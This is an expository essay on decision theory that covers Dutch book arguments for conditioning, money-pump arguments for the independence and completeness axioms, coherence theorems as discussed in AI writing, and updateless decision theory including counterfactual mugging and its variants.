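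Briggs also distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal what Briggs calls self-doubt, which is less blameworthy. Someone whose credences obey the laws of probability, and who knows what those credences are, must satisfy Reflection if they are certain that they will condition and that their evidence will be true. If they violate it, they therefore doubt one of those two things, often rightly. On Briggs's account, the person about to take LSQ is not incoherent, because they predict a bad change of belief without endorsing it. The agent in the football example is incoherent, because it has adopted a rule that, by its own Friday credences, will make it sell an 80-cent ticket for 50 cents.

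### Seeing the bookmaker coming

Isaac Levi in 1987 and Patrick Maher in 1992 objected that an agent that looks ahead will refuse the first bets. On Friday it can see that buying the two tickets leads to a loss of 15 cents, so it buys neither.

This works if the bookmaker then makes no more offers. But suppose that she will offer 50 cents for a ticket on a win whenever the striker plays, whatever the agent did on Friday. An agent that knows it will accept this offer already faces an average loss of 15 cents. Without the Friday tickets, it will lose 50 cents with probability 0.4, gain 50 cents with probability 0.1, and otherwise break even. The Friday tickets are fair, so buying them makes the loss certain without changing the average. If the bookmaker pays the agent one cent to take them, the agent will prefer a certain loss of 14 cents to an average loss of 15. Briggs finds Skyrms's 1993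 reply to Levi and Maher compelling.

Looking ahead therefore helps only if the agent can also control what it does on Saturday. If it can't, it should be willing on Friday to pay up to 15 cents to stop itself from selling. An updateless agent that carries out its policy refuses the sale without having to pay.

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, suggest that an agent can also avoid the sure loss by setting its Friday prices to fit the price it knows it will later put on a win. If that later price is 50 cents, the agent should charge 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 cents, on Friday for a ticket that pays if the striker plays and the team wins. The price of the conditional ticket then falls to 50 cents, which leaves the bookmaker no price difference to exploit. They conclude that Teller's bets force the agent to post certain odds at the start, but do not force it to change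 its beliefs by conditioning.

This is right about what the bookmaker can enforce, but an agent that lowers its price to escape the certain loss can still lose money on average. If its credence really has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25, it no longer thinks that the striker matters, and conditioning requires it to leave its price at 50 cents. If its credence is still 0.4 and it only posts the lower price, it will sell for 25 cents a ticket that it believes is worth 40, which replaces a certain loss of 15 cents with an average loss of 15 cents. Bacchus and colleagues accept the separation of odds from beliefs because they hold that people lose money by betting badly, whatever they believe.

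They also note that the scheme works only if the bookmaker can buy the ticket back after the agent learns *E* and before anyone knows whether *H* is true. In the football example the club announces the line-up before the match, but evidence often arrives in no fixed order.

### Plans and changes of mind

Teller defended conditioning with an example about a race between two men. If you think each equally likely to win, and then learn only that one of them did, he thought it would be absurd to become more confident in one than in the other. Bacchus and colleagues add that the men have similar records and have trained equally hard, but the second needs the victory to save his dying daughter's life. You think motivation makes little difference, so you expect a tie and give each man the same tiny chance of winning. When you learn that there was a winner, you decide that you underrated motivation,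 and you now favour the second man.

Conditioning would have left the two men equally likely to win, yet this change of mind seems reasonable. If you did not expect the change, the bookmaker could not have exploited it, because she could not have known the day before which way to bet. If you had expected it and thought it sound, you would already have considered the second man more likely to win a race that did not end in a tie, and conditioning would have led you to the same opinion.

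Economists often defend conditioning by appeal to planning. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* gives dynamic consistency as the main justification for conditioning: an expected-utility maximiser that assigns new probabilities after each event will still want to do what it planned only if those probabilities are the ones conditioning produces. An updateless agent does what it planned without assigning new probabilities, so this argument gives it no reason to start assigning them.

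The 15-cent book also works when the agent makes every commitment on Friday. A plan to sell a ticket for 50 cents if the striker plays is itself a bet. The agent will receive 50 cents if she plays, which it values at 25 cents on Friday, and will owe $1 if she plays and the team wins, which it values at a loss of 40 cents. The plan therefore loses 15 cents on average, and adding the two Friday tickets makes that loss certain. The argument thus constrains the combination of bets that an agent plans at the start. It gives no reason to fault an agent that planned to sell only at 80 cents but unexpectedly changed its mind about the striker after seeing the line-up.

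Even this constraint is weaker than it looks for an agent that compares whole policies, because, as with the one-time bets, such an agent will refuse a dominated set of trades whether or not it maximises expected utility. An agent that considers only the worst outcome of each policy would charge a full dollar for a ticket on a win, even after seeing the striker in the line-up, and the bookmaker cannot force a sure loss on it either. The updateless agent set its selling price at 80 cents because it averaged its winnings over the prior, and the threat of a sure loss does not by itself show that it had to average them.

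## The view that every rational agent must maximise expected utility

An agent can avoid a sure loss and still rank whole policies by their worst results. Those who hold that every rational agent must maximise expected utility rule out such rankings with an argument about preferences. They start from a theorem that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms maximises expected utility, then argue that an agent that breaks the axioms does badly by its own standards. Most of the dispute is about the independence axiom.

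### How independence makes value linear

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. They considered an agent that ranks lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Its ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that, for any lotteries *L* and *M*, the agent likes *L* at least as much as *M* exactly when

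EU(*L*) ≥ EU(*M*).

The zero and the unit of *u* are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, and the agent's preferences fix everything else.

To see where independence comes in, take again the agent for whom nothing has utility 0, $1 million has utility 0.7 and $3 million has utility 1. The figure of 0.7 means that the agent is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a 70% chance of $3 million. (Continuity guarantees that some such percentage exists.) Now offer it a 50% chance of $1 million, a 20% chance of $3 million and a 30% chance of nothing. By independence, we can take the $1 million out of this lottery and put a 70% chance of $3 million in its place, and the agent will like the new lottery exactly as much as the old one. The new lottery's chance of $3 million is

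0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.55,

and it otherwise gives nothing. But 0.55 is also the expected utility of the original lottery. We can reduce any lottery over these outcomes to a chance of $3 million in the same way, and the agent prefers whichever chance is larger.

For this agent, moving one percentage point of probability from winning nothing to winning $1 million adds 0.007 to the value of a lottery, whatever else the lottery contains. This is what it means for value to be linear in probability. An agent that violates independence might value that percentage point highly when it removes the last risk of winning nothing, but hardly at all when that risk is about a half with or without the change. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post whose author rejects the axiom, notes that such an agent can still rank all lotteries consistently.

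The same post distinguishes how much an agent values an outcome it is sure to get from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *u*, which comes from the agent's choices between lotteries and so already includes its attitude to risk. The agent above may think that $1 million is 90% as good as $3 million and still give it a utility of 0.7, because it likes to gamble. According to the post, people confuse these quantities when they think it obvious, without any theorem, that a rational agent should weight the goodness of each outcome by its probability. The theorem shows only that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were averaging *u*, which gives no reason to average how much the agent values sure outcomes.

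### Paying twice to end up where you started

The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violations of independence in 1953. The supposed fault is easiest to see in a two-stage version. Let *A* be $1 million for sure, and let *B* be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing. Suppose an agent prefers *A* to *B*, but prefers an 11% chance of *B* to an 11% chance of *A*. Many people share the second preference, which amounts to preferring a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million.

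As in Gustafsson's example with $1 million and $3 million, no choice of utilities fits both preferences.

Someone is about to draw one ticket from a set numbered 1 to 100, and the agent holds a promise of *A* if the number is 11 or lower. An exploiter offers to replace *A* with *B* for a penny. The agent prefers an 11% chance of *B* to an 11% chance of *A*, so it pays. If the number is 12 or higher, the agent gets nothing and has lost a penny. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent gets *B*, and the exploiter offers to change *B* back to *A* for another penny. The agent prefers *A* to *B*, so it pays again.

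| | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts both swaps | $1 million − 2¢ | −1¢ |
| Agent refuses both swaps | $1 million | $0 |

Refusing both swaps dominates accepting them.

This pump works against an agent that treats each offer as the only one it will ever get, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls myopic choice. It also works against a naive agent, which picks the best plan at the start (swap once, then keep *B*) without considering whether it will follow through. But an agent that looks ahead refuses to pay the first penny, because it foresees that it will change *B* back to *A* if it wins, so the penny would buy nothing.

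### A pump for agents that look ahead

Gustafsson changes the scheme so that the agent pays because it looks ahead. The agent now starts with the option it prefers, an 11% chance of *B*. The exploiter offers to go away for a penny. If the agent refuses and the ticket is 11 or lower, the exploiter will offer to exchange *B* for *A* at no charge.

| Policy | Tickets 1–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|
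| Pay the exploiter to go away | *B* − 1¢ | −1¢ |
| Refuse to pay, then exchange *B* for *A* | *A* | $0 |
| Refuse to pay, then keep *B* | *B* | $0 |

The agent reasons backwards from the last choice. If it gets a winning ticket, it will prefer *A* to *B*, so it will make the exchange. Refusing to pay now amounts to taking an 11% chance of *A*. Paying gives it an 11% chance of *B*, less a penny, which it prefers, so it pays. It ends up a penny worse off on every ticket than if it had turned down both offers.

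*On The Independence Axiom* claims that an agent that predicts its own later choices is immune to money pumps. This is true of the two-swap scheme but not of Gustafsson's. The post concedes that such an agent may settle for a plan that is dominated when evaluated at the start.

One objection is that the agent does nothing wrong by paying. It knows that it would exchange *B* for *A* later, so keeping *B* for free was never an option. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is sensible given the agent's preferences, but he criticises those preferences because they are the reason the agent cannot trust itself to keep *B*.

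Gustafsson lists the premises that this conclusion needs. A rational agent must expect to choose rationally later, at least if it has made no mistake so far, and it must choose separably. It must not knowingly pay for something that it could have kept by refusing every offer. If it prefers one thing to another, it must prefer it by enough to pay at least a tiny amount for the swap. He also assumes that an agent could face such a tree, and that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation. His reason for the last premise is that whether you are rational should not depend on whom you happen to meet.

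The premise about margins matters more than it may seem to. The agent from the one-time bets picks the package with the best worst result and breaks ties by the best result. It prefers *A* to *B*, because *B* might pay nothing. It prefers an 11% chance of *B* to an 11% chance of *A*, because either might pay nothing and *B* has the larger prize. But it will not pay a penny for the better chance, since its worst result would then be the loss of a penny instead of nothing. Neither pump takes any money from it. Gustafsson's premises still imply that it is irrational, because it has a preference without a margin.

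The theorem also requires a slightly stronger form of independence than this pump supports. An agent might prefer *A* to *B* and yet be indifferent between an 11% chance of each. For this case, Gustafsson makes *A* slightly worse, but still better than *B*. The agent then prefers an 11% chance of *B* to an 11% chance of the worsened *A*, so the same pump works. This step relies on transitivity, and his full argument for the stronger axiom also relies on completeness.

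### Allais's own lotteries

Allais offered people a choice between $1 million for sure and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure million, but most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the prizes are assigned to 100 tickets, tickets 1 to 11 give the same options in both choices: *A*, which is $1 million for sure, or *B*, which is a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Tickets 12 to 100 all pay $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second, and independence requires people to ignore that difference.

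Gustafsson describes a money pump for these preferences that works however the agent ranks *A* and *B* on their own. It starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, the agent will hold an 11% chance of *A* and an 89% chance of nothing. On tails, the agent will hold an 11% chance of *B* and an 89% chance of $1 million. After the coin lands, but before anyone draws a ticket, the exploiter will offer a swap for two cents.

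| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the swap | 11% chance of *A*, otherwise nothing | 11% chance of *B*, otherwise $1 million |
| With the swap | 11% chance of *B*, otherwise nothing | $1 million for sure |

An agent with Allais's preferences will accept the swap whichever way the coin lands. Yet before the toss, both rows of the table give it a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, so it will pay two cents for chances it already has. If the exploiter offers at the start to go away for one cent, the agent will pay that to save the other cent, although it could have kept its original gamble for free. The argument assumes nothing about how cautious the agent should be, because even a very timid agent would rather lose one cent than two when everything else is the same.

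Gustafsson uses the same money pump against the preferences that Daniel Ellsberg described. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both bets reverses their preference, just as changing tickets 12 to 100 does in Allais's case.

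*On The Independence Axiom* defends people who choose as Allais described. The two lotteries in each choice share an 89% chance of the same result, which is a million in the first choice and nothing in the second, and a person who considers their total exposure should respond to that difference. This defence is reasonable for a single choice, but it fits the coin case badly. An agent that considered its total exposure there would see that the swaps change nothing and would refuse them. The agent in that case accepts them only because it judges each swap after the coin has landed and ignores what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

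Another defence is that the lotteries have more outcomes than Allais counted. Getting nothing after giving up a sure million may feel much worse than getting nothing from a long shot. Suppose a person gives $5 million a utility of 1, $1 million 0.85, ordinary nothing 0 and the painful kind of nothing −1. Turning down *A* for *B* is then worth (10 − 1)/11, or about 0.82, which is less than 0.85, so they take *A*. A 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10 and an 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0935, so they take the chance of $5 million. Both choices maximise expected utility. Schwarz notes in his blog posts on decision theory that distinguishing outcomes more finely in this way removes the apparent violations in many supposed counterexamples.

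If we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, all behaviour maximises some expected utility and nothing violates the theory. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) points out that someone who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might value an apple more at the third swap than at the first. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. This keeps the theory from being empty, but whether the Allais preferences are irrational then depends partly on whether it is rational to mind losing a certainty, which is not a question about money pumps.

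### Hammond's derivation

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), the economist Peter Hammond derives independence from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees, without using payments. Suppose that the agent will get a choice between *A* and *B*, which can now be any lotteries, with probability *p* > 0, and will otherwise get *C*. Leaving ties aside, the core of the derivation goes as follows.

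1. At the start, the agent can plan to take *A* if it gets the choice, or plan to take *B*.
2. The plan to take *A* gives a *p* chance of *A*, otherwise *C*. If the agent cares only about the final probabilities, and not about how many stages produce them, it adopts this plan exactly when it prefers a *p* chance of *A*, otherwise *C*, to a *p* chance of *B*, otherwise *C*.
3. A dynamically consistent agent does what it planned. So if it gets the choice, it takes *A* exactly when it had that preference at the start.
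4. A separable agent chooses as it would if *A* and *B* were all that it had ever been offered. So it takes *A* exactly when it prefers *A* to *B*. At this step the agent discards the branch not taken, and *C* no longer counts for anything.
5. Steps 3 and 4 describe the same choice. The agent therefore prefers *A* to *B* exactly when it prefers a *p* chance of *A*, otherwise *C*, to a *p* chance of *B*, otherwise *C*. This is independence.

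The staged Allais case is an example of the conflict. There, *p* is 11% and *C* is getting nothing, and the agent plans at step 2 to take *B* but takes *A* at step 4.

The derivation covers every *A*, *B* and *C* only if the agent might face any tree of this shape. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) keeps this feature by considering all finite decision trees, together with the smaller trees that remain after each move. Hammond regards this paper as an advance on the earlier one.

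Hammond saw his conditions as part of valuing acts by their consequences, which Levi quotes him as calling "almost unquestioned". Levi also reports Hammond's view that much of the controversy over independence would go away once people saw what valuing acts this way implies. But it does not imply step 4 by itself. An agent that ranks whole policies by the lotteries they produce also cares only about consequences, including those on branches it may not reach.

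Step 4 therefore needs its own defence. The natural one is that once the ticket turns out to be 11 or lower, nothing that would have happened on tickets 12 to 100 can help or harm the agent. Gustafsson treats an option that the agent passed up earlier as a sunk cost, and also argues at length against resolute choice. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts that Hammond's reasoning is valid, but denies that it makes independence necessary, because an agent can stick to its plans and give up separability. We cannot tell from the Allais preferences alone whether the agent should give up its plans or separability.

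### Paying not to know

Agents that violate independence may also refuse free information, as the economist Peter Wakker argued in 1988. In an example that again uses the Allais agent, someone has drawn a ticket but not yet shown it. If the number is 11 or lower, the agent will receive *A* or *B*, whichever it names. It can name one now, or first find out, for free, whether the ticket is a winner.

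If the agent chooses between *A* and *B* now, it chooses *B*, because it prefers an 11% chance of *B* to an 11% chance of *A*. If it first learns that the ticket has won, it chooses *A*. Finding out before choosing therefore replaces its 11% chance of *B* with an 11% chance of *A*, so it would pay a penny not to be told.

An agent that maximises expected utility never does this in the ordinary case. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof in 1967. Let *E* range over the things the agent might learn, and *a* over the acts open to it. Then

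Σ P(*E*) · max EU(*a* given *E*) ≥ max Σ P(*E*) · EU(*a* given *E*).

An agent that chooses after learning can pick the best act for each thing it might learn, whereas one that chooses beforehand must pick a single act for all of them. Choosing after learning is worth at least as much, because the agent could always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the value of the whole gamble is the average of the values of its parts, and an agent that violates independence does not value gambles this way.

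This may be the most persuasive argument for independence, because it does not depend on anyone exploiting the agent. A doctor who paid to avoid seeing a relevant test result before choosing a treatment would seem irrational even if nobody profited from it. But Schwarz warns that Good's theorem has counterexamples without its assumptions. One assumption is that getting the information does not itself change the payoffs, as it might if other people react to what you know.

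The Allais agent also may not object to the information itself. If it could find out that the ticket was a winner and still be sure of saying *B*, it would have no reason to pay. It wants to avoid later choosing *A*, which it would do because it would then ignore the losing tickets. So the argument works against an agent that both breaks independence and chooses separably, as do Gustafsson's pumps.

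### Coherence without axioms?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought arguments of this kind into writing about advanced AI in 2007 and 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed them, including in the essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He asks what an agent must be like if it never uses a dominated strategy, rather than starting from axioms. In one example, a hospital administrator named Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert funds the transplant but not the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. To avoid such waste, he must act as if he put one consistent price on a life. If that price is $500,000, he funds the options that cost less than that per life,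 unless they are too large for his budget, and turns down the rest.

The example involves no chance, and Robert does not need to think about a price. Yudkowsky presents it as one of many "coherence theorems". Together, these are meant to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies can be seen as assigning probabilities and maximising expected utility. Garrabrant disputes the step that extends the idea to uncertain outcomes.

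The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems. He uses the term for a theorem showing, without further assumptions about the agent, that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not qualify, because it starts from the four axioms and does not concern dominance. Nor do the Dutch book results, which constrain credences rather than preferences. Wald's theorem does concern dominated policies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

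Completeness is the main point of disagreement. Suppose an agent can't compare an apple with an orange, even if we add a penny to either. It swaps an apple for an orange, then swaps the orange for an apple less a penny. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has lost a penny for nothing. It could have avoided this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it had already turned down.

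Gustafsson has a longer money pump for agents with incomplete preferences, in which an agent that fears picking the worse option later pays at the start to avoid the risk. He acknowledges that the argument would fail if an agent had to keep to a tie-breaking rule, and he excludes such rules by assuming separability. His case for completeness therefore depends on separability, as does his case for independence.

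One reply to Thornley is that every theorem has assumptions, and nobody expects a plain-English summary to list them all. A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that Yudkowsky never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that people who object to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have often misunderstood which theorems he means. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI system will behave. These replies reduce the disagreement, but Thornley is right that no theorem derives expected utility maximisation from avoiding dominated strategies alone. Defenders of expected utility therefore have to argue for completeness and separability as premises.

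Dutch book arguments also have trouble justifying continuity. Bales describes an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and the same amount to avoid any smaller chance. The agent reduces its risk by paying, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though the payment may look excessive when the chance is tiny. Bales suggests either treating continuity as a simplifying assumption or doing without it. Without it, an agent might have an ordered list of utilities, with the second counting only when two options tie on the first.

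Bales also doubts that capable AI systems will fully satisfy the axioms, because being exploitable in theory does no harm unless someone knows the agent's preferences and can take advantage of them, and because satisfying the axioms takes computation that the system could use for other things. His example is company boards, which often decide by majority vote. If one director prefers *X* to *Y* to *Z*, another *Y* to *Z* to *X*, and a third *Z* to *X* to *Y*, the board will prefer *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z* and *Z* to *X*. Firms under heavy competitive pressure still use majority voting. This is evidence against the prediction that successful agents will maximise expected utility, but Gustafsson can accept it, because he claims only that such preferences are irrational, not that anyone who has them will be exploited.

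## How an agent with a fixed prior chooses a policy

The money pumps for independence exploit an agent that, at each choice, ignores the branches it can no longer reach. An updateless agent never ignores a branch in this way, because it compares whole policies. In its usual form, the rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

Σ P(*w*) · U(*w*, π), summed over the possible worlds *w*.

Here P(*w*) is the prior probability of world *w*, and U(*w*, π) is the utility of what happens in *w* if the agent follows π. U depends on the whole policy because what happens in one world may depend on what the agent would have done in another. For example, whether Bob steals from Alice depends on what she would do if he stole from her.

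### Worlds as programs

Wei Dai arrived at the rule by asking how to design a decision-making program. *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the agent as a program *S* that receives an input *X*, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. A possible world is a larger program that runs *S* at certain points. The agent's choice of output for *X* determines what *S* returns everywhere it runs on *X*, including inside someone else's prediction of what the agent will do.

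The agent can ignore any world that never runs *S* on *X* and in which nothing depends on what *S* would return, because that world adds the same amount to the total whatever the agent chooses. Dai points out that the agent need not set the probability of such worlds to zero and scale up the rest. An agent that conditions drops every world that conflicts with its observation, while Dai's agent drops only the worlds that its choice cannot affect.

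In the 2009 version, the agent chose each output separately, so its choices could be badly coordinated. In the earlier choice between $10 and $20, mismatched choices earn nothing. According to LessWrong, this version might settle for $10 there if its prior made $10 the likely choice on the other side. Dai's 2010 revision has the agent choose a whole policy at once, so it takes $20 on both sides.

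An updateless agent does not have to rank policies by this sum, and Dai uses it only when the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose an agent wants a manuscript to survive in at least one of two possible worlds, but cares much less whether it survives in both. The value of saving it in one world then depends on what happens in the other, so we cannot value each world separately and add the results. For such cases, Dai defines utility over the whole list of world histories.

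### Why the best policy usually matches conditioning

A farmer listens to the weather forecast and then decides whether to cover a crop. Covering it costs $100, and a frost on an uncovered crop costs $300. The farmer's prior is:

| | Frost | No frost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of frost | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No forecast of frost | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

To value an act, an updateless farmer takes each world where that forecast occurs, multiplies the act's result there by the world's prior probability, and adds up the products. A farmer who conditions first does the same calculation after rescaling those probabilities so that they sum to 1.

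| Observation | Act | Contribution to the prior sum | Value after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of frost | Cover | −$30 | −$100 |
| Forecast of frost | Leave | −$60 | −$200 |
| No forecast of frost | Cover | −$70 | −$100 |
| No forecast of frost | Leave | −$15 | −$21 |

Both farmers cover the crop only if they hear a forecast of frost. The figures in the last column are those in the third divided by 0.3 or 0.7, and dividing two numbers by the same positive number does not change which is larger.

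The general proof's one condition is that the payoff in each world depends only on that world and on the act the agent takes in response to what it observes there. Here *u*(*a*, *w*) is the utility of act *a* in world *w*, and π(*E*) is the act the policy prescribes when the agent observes *E*.

1. The agent makes exactly one observation in each world, so we can group the worlds by observation. The prior sum becomes Σ over *E* of [Σ over *w* in *E* of P(*w*) · *u*(π(*E*), *w*)].
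2. The bracket for *E* depends only on π(*E*). The agent can therefore maximise the whole sum by choosing the best act for each bracket separately.
3. Dividing the bracket for *E* by P(*E*) gives the expected utility of the act after conditioning on *E*. The same act comes out best before and after the division.

If several acts tie, both methods allow any of them. If P(*E*) is zero, the prior sum doesn't constrain what the agent does on *E*, and the ratio that defines conditioning is undefined.

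Peter M. Brown published a theorem of this kind in 1976. His agent chooses in advance how it will revise its credences, knowing that it will later choose whichever act has the highest expected utility by the revised credences. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains that, by the agent's present credences, conditioning has at least as high an expected utility as any other rule, and a higher one for some sets of acts. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives a version in which the evidence can also affect which acts are available. In both versions, the payoff can depend on the act and the world, but not on what the agent would have done given other evidence.

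When the condition in Brown's theorem holds, an updateless agent can find the act that the best policy prescribes without comparing all the policies. Suppose it will make ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two acts. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies. The agent can wait for the answers and compare just two conditional expectations, one for each act.

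In Dai's example with repeated observations, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and the agent must give the probability of red before each draw. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. If it says 0.5 every time, it scores −10 in total. If it instead gives the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, it scores −7.98 whatever the order of the draws, because this in effect assigns probability 1/252 to each of the 252 possible colour sequences. Never changing the forecast is therefore a dominated policy. An updateless agent changes its forecast after each draw, although its prior over the possible orders stays the same.

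### Accuracy instead of payoffs

The same proof works if accuracy is all the agent wants from its credences. Greaves and Wallace (2006) showed in *Justifying conditionalisation* that conditioning is the only rule that maximises expected accuracy, under certain conditions on how we measure accuracy.

One suitable measure is the Brier score, which penalises a credence *q* by (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and by *q*² if it is false. In the football example, the agent's Friday credences were 0.4 that the striker plays and the team wins, and 0.1 that she plays and it does not win. If the agent plans to hold credence *q* in a win when the striker plays, those worlds contribute

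0.4(1 − *q*)² + 0.1*q*²

to the expected penalty. This is lowest at *q* = 0.8, the credence that conditioning gives. Counting the worlds where she does not play as well, the expected penalty is 0.16 for conditioning and 0.25 for staying at 0.5.

The measure must be one on which an agent, whatever its probabilities, expects them to score better than any others. Without this requirement, an agent could condition and then expect some other credences to be more accurate than its new ones. James Joyce defends the requirement by arguing that any probabilities could be the only rational ones to hold, because an agent could learn that they are the objective chances. Alan Hájek has objected to this argument.

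An updateless agent can accept the theorem and still keep its prior. It can even revise a separate working opinion by conditioning, as long as it still ranks policies by the prior. The condition for agreement holds because the accuracy of an opinion in a given world depends only on the opinion the agent holds in that world.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the best-known case of disagreement in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices perfectly and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game until now, and you will never meet Omega again.

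| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 |

Under the prior, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. Given tails, paying is worth −$100. An updateless agent that maximises expected dollars therefore pays, while an agent that conditions on tails refuses.

The proof of agreement fails at its second step. Whether the agent receives the $10,000 on heads depends on what it would do on tails. An agent that conditions on tails ignores the heads worlds, so it ignores the $10,000 even though its choice determines whether that money is paid.

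Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega is right with probability *r*, paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 under the prior and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is better whenever *r* is above 0.505. But the result depends on how the agent ranks policies. An updateless agent that ranks them by their worst results refuses, because the worst result of paying is losing $100 and the worst result of refusing is getting nothing.

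Neither policy dominates the other, so a sure-loss argument alone can't show which is better. It could if the agent were able to bet on the coin at even odds before the toss. An agent that bets $5,050 on tails, and pays Omega if asked, ends up with $4,950 whichever way the coin lands, while one that makes no bet and refuses to pay ends up with nothing. Whatever other bets a refusing agent has made, it would be $4,950 better off in both cases if it added this bet and paid. However, Nesov's agent hears about the coin too late to bet on it.

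Nesov also rules out a contract, signed in advance, that penalizes the agent for refusing to pay. An agent that conditions would have signed one if it had known about the game. According to LessWrong, an agent that counts only what its choices cause would sign only if Omega had not yet examined it to make the prediction. After that, it would consider the prediction settled and refuse to sign, even before learning how the coin landed.

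In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter argues for paying by asking you to imagine that the coin landed heads and Omega gives you nothing because you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays, and if you want to be that kind of person, you should pay when Omega asks. Another commenter replies that heads and tails are no longer equally likely, because the coin has already landed tails. Both have a point, but they disagree about whether you should choose from the standpoint you had before learning the result or the one you have after.

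The same discussion gives a more everyday version. A company has two $100 lottery tickets left, one of which will win $10,000, and your friend Bob buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and he asks you for the $100. Many people would pay him. But Bob might do you another favour, and he might have given you the prize even if you were unwilling to cover a loss. The case therefore gives little support to paying a stranger you will never meet again.

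A commenter imagines another being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. Being a payer is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and being a refuser is worth $10,000*p*, so paying is better only when *p* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent keeps using this *p* after Omega has appeared. If it had thought No-mega likely enough, it would refuse Omega for the sake of a reward it now knows it will not get. So we can't tell whether an updateless agent will pay from a description of Omega's game alone.

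### When both sides of the coin bring a request

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a version in which the agent that conditions does worse however the coin lands. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks you for $100. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Chris Leong and another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it, thought of this version independently.

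| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads, an agent that conditions and looks only at what can still happen may reason that Omega has already made its prediction about tails. Paying will cost $100 and cannot change that prediction, so the agent refuses. It would reason the same way on tails, so it ends up with nothing whichever way the coin lands. An updateless agent compares the four policies and always pays.

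Always paying dominates never paying. The agent that conditions never pays, so it ends up $9,900 poorer in every case than if it had always paid. In the sure-loss argument, the agent with fixed betting prices also chooses a dominated option.

Strictly speaking, the refuser only misses a gain, but Leong's refined version turns this into a loss. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the game and asks you for $1. If the envelope says that you would have refused, Omega does $1 million of damage to you. Someone who always refuses therefore loses $1 million however the coin lands, while someone who always pays loses $1.

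A commenter objects that this version involves extortion, and that giving in encourages more of it. Leong replies that we should assume nobody will ever find out and that Omega will never do this again. The original version avoids the objection because Omega only offers rewards.

### The reply from an agent that conditions

An agent that conditions can still pay in the two-sided game. It may treat its choice as evidence of what it would have done on the other side, as it might when playing against an exact copy of itself. On heads, let *a* be the probability that it would have paid on tails, given that it pays now, and *b* the same probability given that it refuses now. Paying is worth 10,000*a* − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000*b*, so it pays whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.01. It pays for money it will actually receive, and it does not need to give any weight to worlds it has ruled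 out. In the one-sided game, it knows after tails that no reward is coming, so it has no such reason to pay.

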